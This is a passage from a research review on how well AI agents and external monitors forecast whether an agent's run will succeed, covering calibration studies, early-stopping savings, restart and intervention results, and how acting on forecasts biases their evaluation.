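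The clearest evidence that agents forecast poorly comes from their reviews of finished patches. Whether a finished patch will pass the tests is already determined, so uncertainty about the rest of the run can't explain poor forecasts. Yet agents that reviewed finished patches had an AUROC of only 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Agents that saw only the task and the original code scored higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, but the differences are within the margin of error.

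Reviewers could have found at least some of the missing evidence by reading the code. One reviewer saw a plausible one-line fix and gave it an 85% chance of success. Another, told to look for bugs, noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the output and gave the same fix a 25% chance. The patch failed. Across all tasks, telling reviewers to look for bugs raised AUROC to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, but not for GPT, which lowered its estimates for good and bad patches alike.

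In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found errors in the opposite direction. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the working agent how likely it was to resolve the issue with its remaining calls. This is a full running forecast because the agent knew both what it was forecasting and its budget.

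They also measured progress in steps from the start instead of as a share of the run. If an agent finished early, they carried its last forecast forward, so the results at every step cover the same tasks. An honest forecaster's average would then equal the success rate at every step. All ten models' average forecasts were above the success rate, and every Claude Sonnet model's average rose further above it during the run. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. A supervisor could have predicted the Sonnet models' upward revisions, though a test of excess movement might miss such a steady drift.

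The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below its value at step 1, so their final forecasts ranked the tasks worse than their first ones had. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to the speed of the revisions. Confidence rose quickly on tasks that the agent went on to solve and slowly on tasks that it went on to fail. Forecasts for the two groups therefore moved apart at first, then came together again as the agents gradually became optimistic about the failures too.

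Most of the OpenAI models' forecasts improved during the run. For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the estimate made after submitting the fix had a significantly higher AUROC than the first estimate. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine small coding jobs in a row, chosen so that a model could do half of them. A model that accepted a job learned whether its code had worked. By the ninth job, every model still overestimated its chance of success, with an average estimate above 0.5. The estimates predicted quite reliably which jobs a model would accept.

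The two studies of repair tasks disagree about whether confidence rises or falls during a run, possibly because Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks, newer models and a separate reader. They also measured confidence at fractions of the run's length, which can produce a fall by itself. But both studies found estimates that were too high for most of the run, and uncertainty about the future can't justify that.

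### When the first search settles the outcome

An experimenter can also control when the outcome is settled. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving agents false search results. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when its searches returned the right pages, 22.3 when they returned nothing, and 4.7 when they returned text from the wrong pages.

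They then trained a simple predictor, a logistic regression, on what was visible after the first search. Its inputs included how many words the question, the query and the result had in common, how long each text was, and how often the agent used hedging words. On held-out questions, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both scores, reached after a single step, are far above the averages that Li and colleagues found halfway through the research tasks.

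The predictor's AUROC of 0.75 probably came mostly from recognising the false results. Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the correct one exactly in 33.7% of runs with true results, 6.7% of those with plausible results from the wrong pages and 2.0% of those with shuffled text. With equal numbers of runs of each kind, a predictor given only the kind of results the agent was getting would have an AUROC of about 0.79, or 0.71 without the shuffled runs. The experiment therefore shows that early prediction works when something at the start largely decides the outcome and leaves a visible trace, but not that ordinary runs are like this.

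Zhang and colleagues also tested runs in which only the first result was false and later searches worked normally. The agent's score recovered to 39.1, and the AUROC of the same predictor fell to 0.516. They conclude that an early error isn't decisive if the agent can still find good evidence. Prediction was also harder in this test because every run began with the same kind of false result, so the predictor could no longer improve its AUROC by telling one kind of run from another.

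Some of the predictor's evidence came from the agent's words, though the predictor wasn't the agent's own forecast. In both models, longer opening thoughts and more hedging were associated with failure. The agents expressed doubt about the misleading results but followed them anyway. A forecast that used this hedging might have predicted failure.

### Whether training helps

If training on outcomes improves an agent's forecasts without giving it any new information, the agent wasn't fully using the information it already had. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on outcomes with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. Part of the reward was one minus the Brier loss, 1 − (F_t − Y)², where F_t is the agent's stated confidence and Y is the final outcome of the run.

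The first experiments used recorded runs. The model saw the beginning of a run and had to give the next action and a confidence, with rewards for matching the recorded action and for using the right format. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a collection of text adventures. The table compares AUROC over all steps with that of a baseline that knew only the step number and the length of the model's output:

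| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and length only | Trained confidence with those two factored out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The baseline beats the trained model on two of the three environments without using any information about the agent's work. Failed runs last longer, so a high step number is a sign of failure. But the model learned more than this pattern in training. With step number and length factored out, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained model.

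Part of the measured improvement comes from how missing forecasts were scored. The untrained model often left out its numerical forecast, and Hathidara counted each missing one as 0.5. On the steps where the model did give a number, its AUROC was 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld, which reduces the gains from 0.16 and 0.14 to about 0.07 and 0.10. WebShop had too few successes for a similar comparison, and its AUROC of 0.850 has a wide interval, from 0.77 to 0.91, for the same reason.

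The untrained model's stated confidence left out available evidence. Before training, the model's average certainty about its own words, measured by the entropy of its token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.74 on ALFWorld, 0.67 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop. The ALFWorld figure was higher than the AUROC of the model's stated confidence even after training.

The form of the reward made little difference to AUROC on WebShop. Six versions scored between 0.82 and 0.88 with overlapping intervals, compared with 0.56 for training on the task alone. One of the six used the absolute score, which is improper. Proper scores still matter for evaluation, because a comparison of AUROCs doesn't show which reward gives the most accurate probabilities.

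Hathidara then trained a live agent on ALFWorld, using six attempts per task in each round and four variants of the Brier reward. On 128 new tasks, the agent solved about as many as before, but the AUROC of its forecasts over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79, depending on the variant. A control that rewarded only the format reached 0.71. Brier loss over the same steps fell from 0.229 to 0.137–0.157. Since 20% of these steps belonged to successful runs, always forecasting 0.2 would have given a loss of 0.16. Most of the drop in Brier loss therefore came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds, and a smaller part came from distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

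The gain came mainly from recognising hard tasks. At the first step, before the environment had responded, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. All attempts at a task look the same at that point apart from the first action, so the agent must have been ranking tasks. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no significant change for any of the four rewards. These comparisons use only 7 to 13 tasks each, so a modest improvement could have been missed.

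The training method may make this result more likely. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers confidence at every step of every attempt, so the agent learns that the task is hard but not what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. On TextWorld, within-task AUROC did rise by 0.07 in the early steps on the tasks that allowed a comparison. But the control that rewarded only the format did about as well, so Hathidara doesn't attribute the improvement to the confidence reward.

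So the untrained agent's forecasts were flawed, because they left out information it had about the difficulty of its tasks. This doesn't show that it could have predicted, after three steps, which of six attempts at the same task would succeed. Other monitors have also come close to chance on this, and even a perfect forecaster would do no better if the attempts were equally likely to succeed at that point.

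### Running the same prefix again

An experiment that resumes runs from saved prefixes could decide the question. Raghu and colleagues did this for runs that had reached their step limit. To find out whether early forecasts are at fault, an evaluator would do it in the middle of ordinary runs:

1. Choose steps in advance, such as 5, 10 and 20, and save the state of every run that reaches them.
2. Record the agent's forecast at each saved point, asking for its probability of success within the remaining budget.
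3. Resume each saved run several times, with the same agent, settings and budget, and let every continuation finish.
4. Compare the forecasts with the share of continuations that succeed.

The expected Brier loss of a forecast F_t is q_t(1 − q_t) + (F_t − q_t)², where q_t is the probability that the agent succeeds from step t. The first term comes from the outcome still being uncertain, and the second comes from the forecaster's error. Continuing the run many times from step t lets us estimate the two terms separately, while the outcomes of the original runs only let us estimate their sum.

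Estimating the average of the first term takes only two continuations per prefix. They disagree, with one succeeding and the other failing, with probability 2q_t(1 − q_t). Half of the share of pairs that disagree is therefore the average loss from open outcomes. The original run counts as one of the two, so the evaluator needs to resume each saved run only once. In the example with two checks, the results would look like this for the forecaster that ignores the second check:

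| Stage | Pairs that disagree | Loss from open outcomes | Forecaster's total loss | Loss from its own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After first check | 32% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| After second check | 14% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

With 500 runs, the standard error of the loss from open outcomes after the first check would be about 0.01, small enough to detect an error as large as the one in the last row.

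The same idea applies to attempts at a single task. The evaluator compares how often two continuations of the same prefix have different outcomes with how often two separate attempts at the task do. If the rates are equal, nothing that happened during the prefix made success more or less likely, and no forecaster could tell which attempts were more likely to succeed. In the example, the rate is 50% for separate attempts and 32% for continuations from the first check. Half the difference, 0.09, is the resolution a perfect forecaster would have at that check.

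Estimating the highest possible AUROC requires more continuations. One way is to resume each saved run five times and use the share of successes as a forecast of how the original run ended. After the first check in the example, this forecast would have an AUROC of 0.79, just below the true maximum of 0.80. If an agent's own forecasts scored 0.60 halfway through a research task and this method gave 0.62, the agent would be forecasting nearly as well as possible. If the method gave 0.85, the agent would be overlooking a lot of evidence or unable to see it.

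That last possibility is the main limit of the experiment, because a saved state includes facts that the agent hasn't seen. In the Terminal-Bench run where a command failed without printing an error, continuations from step 10 would nearly all fail, yet nothing in the history showed that the agent was in the wrong directory. A forecaster that gave the run a good chance of success would look badly wrong, although it had no way of knowing about the mistake. This may be common, since the turns that reveal a failure tend to come late. Also, if neither the agent nor the environment has any randomness, every continuation from a saved state ends the same way, so every outcome looks settled from the first step.

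The evaluator can account for hidden facts by adding a strong monitor that reads only the history. If continuations show that the outcome is largely settled and the monitor predicts it much better than the agent, the agent's forecasting is at fault. If the monitor does no better, the evidence may be hidden from both. An extra check, such as printing the current directory, might then help the agent more than further training on its forecasts.

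## Whether better forecasts lead to better decisions to stop or continue

A better score doesn't always change what a supervisor does, since a forecast can improve a lot without crossing the supervisor's threshold for stopping the agent. Whether better scores lead to better decisions depends on where the forecasts improve and on what the supervisor can do besides stopping.

### One score covers every threshold

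If a supervisor values a success at 1 and the resources needed to finish the run at c, continuing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above c. Finishing a run that fails wastes c, and stopping a run that would have succeeded gives up 1 − c. If the true probability of success is q and the forecast falls on the wrong side of the threshold c, the expected loss is |q − c|.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gives a way to compare forecasters that includes all proper scores and all simple choices between two actions as special cases. A proper score is therefore a weighted sum of the losses at every threshold from 0 to 1, and proper scores differ only in their weights. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere.

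Brier loss gives every threshold c between 0 and 1 a weight of 2. If a run with forecast F fails, each supervisor whose threshold is below F continues and wastes c. Multiplying these losses by the weight of 2 and integrating from 0 to F gives F². If the run succeeds, each supervisor whose threshold is above F stops and loses 1 − c, and the weighted losses add up to (1 − F)². The log score gives each threshold a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out, grows without limit near 0 and 1.

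A sum over all thresholds can hide a difference at the one that matters. In the example with two checks, suppose that after the first check one forecaster adds 0.1 to every true probability and another subtracts 0.1. Both have a Brier loss of 0.17, but they lead to different decisions about the runs whose true probability is 0.2:

| Supervisor's threshold | Right decision | Forecast of 0.3 | Forecast of 0.1 |
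|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | continue | continue | stop (loses 0.05) |
| 0.25 | stop | continue (loses 0.05) | stop |
| 0.50 | stop | stop | stop |

An evaluator who knows roughly which thresholds people will use can give those more weight. Raghu and colleagues tried weights proportional to c(1 − c)³, and describe weights that favour low thresholds as a way to penalise high forecasts in runs that fail. With the losses defined above, such weights put the heavier penalty on low forecasts in runs that succeed, because a supervisor with a low threshold loses less by continuing a bad run than by stopping a good one. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, a forecast of 1 in a failed run gets a loss of 1/3, and a forecast of 0 in a successful run gets a loss of 2/3. Penalising overconfidence more heavily requires weights that favour high thresholds, such as c³(1 − c).

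*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that scoring only a narrow range of thresholds makes the score proper but not strictly proper. If only thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3 count, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 get the same score, so a forecaster has no reason to distinguish between them. When several users have different thresholds, weights based on the average user may work badly for one of them. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, derives weights with the best worst-case guarantee, but in two simulated experiments the models trained with them weren't uniformly better.

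### The value of waiting

All this assumes that the supervisor chooses only once, between stopping the run now and letting it finish. In practice, the supervisor can let the run continue for a while and then decide again, so comparing even a perfect forecast with the right break-even point can lead to the wrong decision.

In the example, suppose a success is worth 10 and each remaining stage subtracts 1.2 if it is run. If the forecast is 0.2 after the first check, with two stages left, continuing to the second check is better than stopping, even though committing to finish is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2.4 = −0.4. With chance 0.2, the forecast rises to 0.8 at the second check, and finishing is then worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8. With chance 0.8, it falls to 0.05, and the supervisor stops because finishing would lose 0.7. Continuing to the second check is therefore worth 0.2 × 6.8 − 1.2 = +0.16, compared with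 0 for stopping immediately.

These are the results for 1,000 runs:

| Rule | Successes | Stages paid for | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every run | 500 | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| Stop when committing to finish would lose money | 400 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Also allow for the option to stop later | 480 | 2,600 | 1,680 |

The value of waiting depends on how much the forecast is expected to move. Suppose the second check could move the forecast only from 0.2 to 0.3 or 0.1, with equal chance. Finishing would be worth 1.8 at 0.3 and −0.2 at 0.1, so waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1.8 − 1.2 = −0.3, and the supervisor should stop. The forecast is 0.2 and correct in both cases. To choose well, the supervisor also needs to know how similar forecasts have moved in past runs, especially how often they have crossed the point at which the decision changes.

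Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a related problem in which a model can stop reasoning and use a fallback, such as a human expert. Their rule stops the model when its chance of success drops below the value of the fallback. They prove that, with exact probabilities, this rule is never worse than always finishing. But it can be worse than deciding once at a fixed later point, because some of the runs it stops would have recovered by then.

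In the example, if running costs are ignored and handing over to a person is worth 0.3 of a success, the rule hands over at a forecast of 0.2 and gets 0.3. Waiting for the second check would get 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Over all runs, the rule averages 0.56, while deciding only after the second check averages 0.61. Still, Davidov and colleagues' rule beat every alternative they tried on two sets of mathematics problems, so such recoveries may have mattered little there.

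### A hard task or a bad run

Restarting a run helps only if a new attempt would be more likely to succeed, so a supervisor needs to know more than the current run's chance of success. If every attempt at a task has a 10% chance, a fresh attempt is no better than the current one.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used large collections of repeated attempts at the same tasks to test how well monitors distinguish failing attempts from successful ones within a task. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor based only on how often the other attempts at a task had failed reached an AUROC of 0.945 across all runs but only 0.5, or chance, within a task. Early in a run, monitors based on the agent's actions or its internal activations mostly had within-task AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. These rose later in the run in some collections, reaching 0.65 after 20 turns on the Llama runs,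 but stayed near 0.5 for a stronger coding model.

Researchers replayed recorded runs to see how many tasks an agent could solve with a fixed number of tokens. With 2 million tokens, one agent solved 162 tasks when it chose them by their estimated chance of success per token, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. On another agent's runs, adding a monitor that could stop attempts after five turns reduced the number of tasks solved by between 0.6 and 4.2, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero.

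In simulations with monitors of known quality, early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. On a second collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million, probably because with a small budget the agent attempts only tasks it usually solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

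These figures apply to a supervisor who can choose among many tasks and already knows something about their difficulty. Someone who must attempt every task once can still save money by stopping early on the hard ones. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the monitor has detected a hard task or a bad run.

### What early stopping saves

Ruan and colleagues measured savings of this kind with their probes on internal activations. They set a threshold for each of the first six rounds so that about 90% of successful runs would pass all of them. This saved 25% to 60% of the generated tokens across two environments and three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters). The probes weren't trained on the test tasks, but their scores may still have reflected how hard each task was, and Ruan and colleagues didn't compare attempts at the same task. They also didn't measure what new attempts could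 achieve with the saved tokens.

The savings are smaller for stronger agents on longer tasks. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, 2026) trained a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. It reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, and raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it saved 14.6–20.4% of tokens across four agents. But a rule that only counted steps saved 10–12%, which means much of the monitor's saving came from the tendency of long runs to fail.

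The monitor's own cost can cancel the savings. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a simple condition for early stopping to reduce the cost per solved task:

share of running costs saved > monitoring cost as a share of running costs + share of successes lost.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.747, when it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Stopping runs early saved 16% of running costs but also ended 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. Monitoring cost 45% as much as the runs themselves, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%. On a benchmark with more expensive runs, the same monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 26.5%.

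Liang and colleagues' own small monitor cost far less to run, but its results show that a fixed threshold can behave very differently on two benchmarks even when AUROC is nearly the same. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor's AUROC was 0.622 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.614 on SWE-bench Pro. The same threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro.

That agent lost more than a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, but its cost per solved task fell by 24%. This is good value for someone with many interchangeable tasks, though anyone who needed those particular repairs done would have been better off without the monitor.

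### Restarting a run or correcting it

A supervisor can also use an alarm to try to get more successes. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of restarting stopped runs. In a cold restart, the agent keeps nothing from the old run. In the other, the agent starts a new conversation but can inspect, apply or discard the old run's code changes.

For Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of tasks without a monitor, they used a target false-alarm rate of 25%. Out of every 100 runs, the alarms then stopped about 23 that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues' recovery rates imply these changes per 100 runs:

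| Restart | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net change | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 | 18.2% |
| With the old changes available | 6.6 | 1.4 | +5.2 | 43.8% |

The cold restarts indirectly test what the alarms detected. About 16 of the 39 stopped runs would have succeeded if left alone, and about 16 succeeded after a cold restart. A fresh attempt was therefore no more likely to succeed than the run it replaced, as one would expect if the alarms mostly picked out hard tasks. The test used 100 tasks with five runs each, so the alarms may still have contained some information about individual runs. Cold restarts did somewhat better for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, adding 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. This fits Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' finding that weaker agents' failures are easier to predict.

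Keeping the old changes added 5 points over a cold restart, and 3 of these came from rescuing runs that the monitor should never have stopped. So a better response to the alarms made up for the monitor's errors. But it used 43.8% more tokens, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether using the extra tokens in some other way, such as on restarts chosen at random, would have done as well.

Interfering with a run while it continues can be much worse. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic, a small model trained to predict failure. When the critic predicted failure, the system either warned the agent or undid its last action and made it try again. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. Yet on HotpotQA, even the least harmful version cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5%. The best versions lowered a second agent's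 success rate by 2.3 percentage points and left a third's unchanged.

The AUROC may overstate how well the critic judged individual runs, because the held-out data came from only 21 tasks. But the main problem was the interventions themselves, not poor forecasts. Qwen-3-8B solved 57% of the HotpotQA questions without interference, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when the same number of interventions came at random. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, which often led the agent to abandon a right answer it already had.

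Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention should help only if more than 82% of runs fail. About 89% did, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

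On HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better run would add 7 to 11. Even a perfect forecast would have added less than a second attempt, though a second attempt takes more compute and a real judge would sometimes choose the wrong run.

These studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Ruan and colleagues measure token use and accept the loss of one success in ten, whereas Vasudev and colleagues measure successes and change the agent's course. Wang and colleagues' restarts succeed largely because they limit the damage from false alarms. These results are consistent with Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' finding that early monitoring reveals little about a particular run beyond the difficulty of its task. The case for stopping hopeless work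 to save tokens is therefore fairly strong, but the case for using an early forecast to rescue a run is weak unless the rescue does little harm when the forecast is wrong.

### When acting on a forecast hides the outcome

Forecasts become harder to evaluate once a supervisor acts on them. In the example, suppose the forecaster is truthful and the supervisor stops every run with a forecast below 0.3. Of 1,000 runs, 400 then finish, and 380 of those succeed.

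If an evaluator keeps only the finished runs, the forecasts of 0.8 after the first check look too low, because 95% of the finished runs with that forecast succeeded. Counting the stopped runs as failures makes the same forecasts look too high, because only 380 of the 500 runs (76%) count as successes. The forecasts of 0.2 look too high by a wider margin, because all of those runs count as failures. A forecaster trained on these labels would learn to forecast 0 instead of 0.2. If it forecast 0 for every run, the supervisor would stop them all, the evaluator would record only failures, and the forecaster would get a perfect Brier loss.

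The usual corrections for censored runs don't solve this. They work only if the recorded history contains every reason for stopping that is related to the outcome, and if every kind of run has some chance of continuing. A fixed alarm rule meets the first condition but violates the second, because it stops every run whose forecast falls below 0.3. A person who stops runs partly on an unrecorded hunch may violate both.

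Stopping runs early can hide forecasting errors. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of success to a kind of run that would succeed 60% of the time, the supervisor will stop all such runs and never see the successes that would have revealed the error.

A rescue changes the outcome rather than hiding it. Suppose a certain kind of run succeeds 20% of the time without help and 70% with it, and the supervisor helps whenever the forecast is below 0.3. If the forecast is 0.2, the supervisor helps and 70% of the runs succeed. If the forecast is 0.7, the supervisor doesn't help and 20% succeed. Neither forecast matches the resulting success rate, and no other single number would. The proof that honest forecasting gives the best trajectory score doesn't apply here, because it assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

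The solution is to ask for two probabilities, the chance of success if the supervisor leaves the run alone and the chance with help. These stay at 0.2 and 0.7 whatever the supervisor decides. They are also more useful, because the supervisor should help where help raises the chance of success most, which may not be where the forecast is lowest. Helping a run that would go from 40% to 80% is a better use of someone's time than helping one that would stay at 5%.

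### Keeping some outcomes visible

The simplest remedy is silent monitoring, in which the monitor records its forecasts and alarms but nobody acts on them. Every run finishes, so an evaluator can later work out what any stopping rule would have saved and lost. Liang et al. and Esfandyaridoulabi et al. replayed finished runs this way.

Silent monitoring requires paying for every failing run, and reliable guarantees need many successful ones. Ruan and colleagues calculate that showing with 95% confidence that a rule keeps 98% of successes takes at least 149 successful runs, and showing that it keeps 99% takes at least 299. These minimums are enough only if the rule stops none of those runs. If the agent succeeds in one run out of five, getting 299 successes takes about 1,500 runs. Silent monitoring also can't show what a rescue would have achieved, because nobody attempts one.

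A cheaper remedy is to ignore some alarms at random. Suppose the supervisor exempts one run in ten from being stopped. In the example, about 50 of the 500 runs forecast at 0.2 after the first check would then continue, and about 10 would succeed. The evaluator gives each of these 50 runs a weight of ten to account for the runs that the supervisor stopped. The estimated success rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. At the prices used earlier, finishing the 50 runs costs 120 and brings in 100, for a net cost of 20, compared with 200 for finishing all 500.

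The supervisor should choose the exempt runs at the start, because with a separate draw at every alarm, a run with five alarms would have only a one in 100,000 chance of finishing. Random exemption is unacceptable when the alarm warns of serious harm, such as the agent deleting a customer's data. The supervisor may then be able to stop the real run and continue a copy in an isolated environment, which again requires restoring the state exactly.

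To measure whether help rescues runs, the supervisor has to help a random subset of the runs that raise an alarm and compare them with the rest. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without intervention. This gives a fair estimate of the overall change, but their recovery and disruption rates also reflect chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, comparing two runs of each task will give recovery and disruption rates of about 50% even when nobody intervenes. Resuming from the same saved point several times with help and several times without would separate the effect of the help from chance.

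A small pilot also provides the least evidence about the harm from intervening when the agent fails often, which is when intervention looks most promising. If an agent fails 89% of the time, one pass through 50 tasks contains only five or six successes from which to estimate how often intervention ruins a run that would have succeeded.
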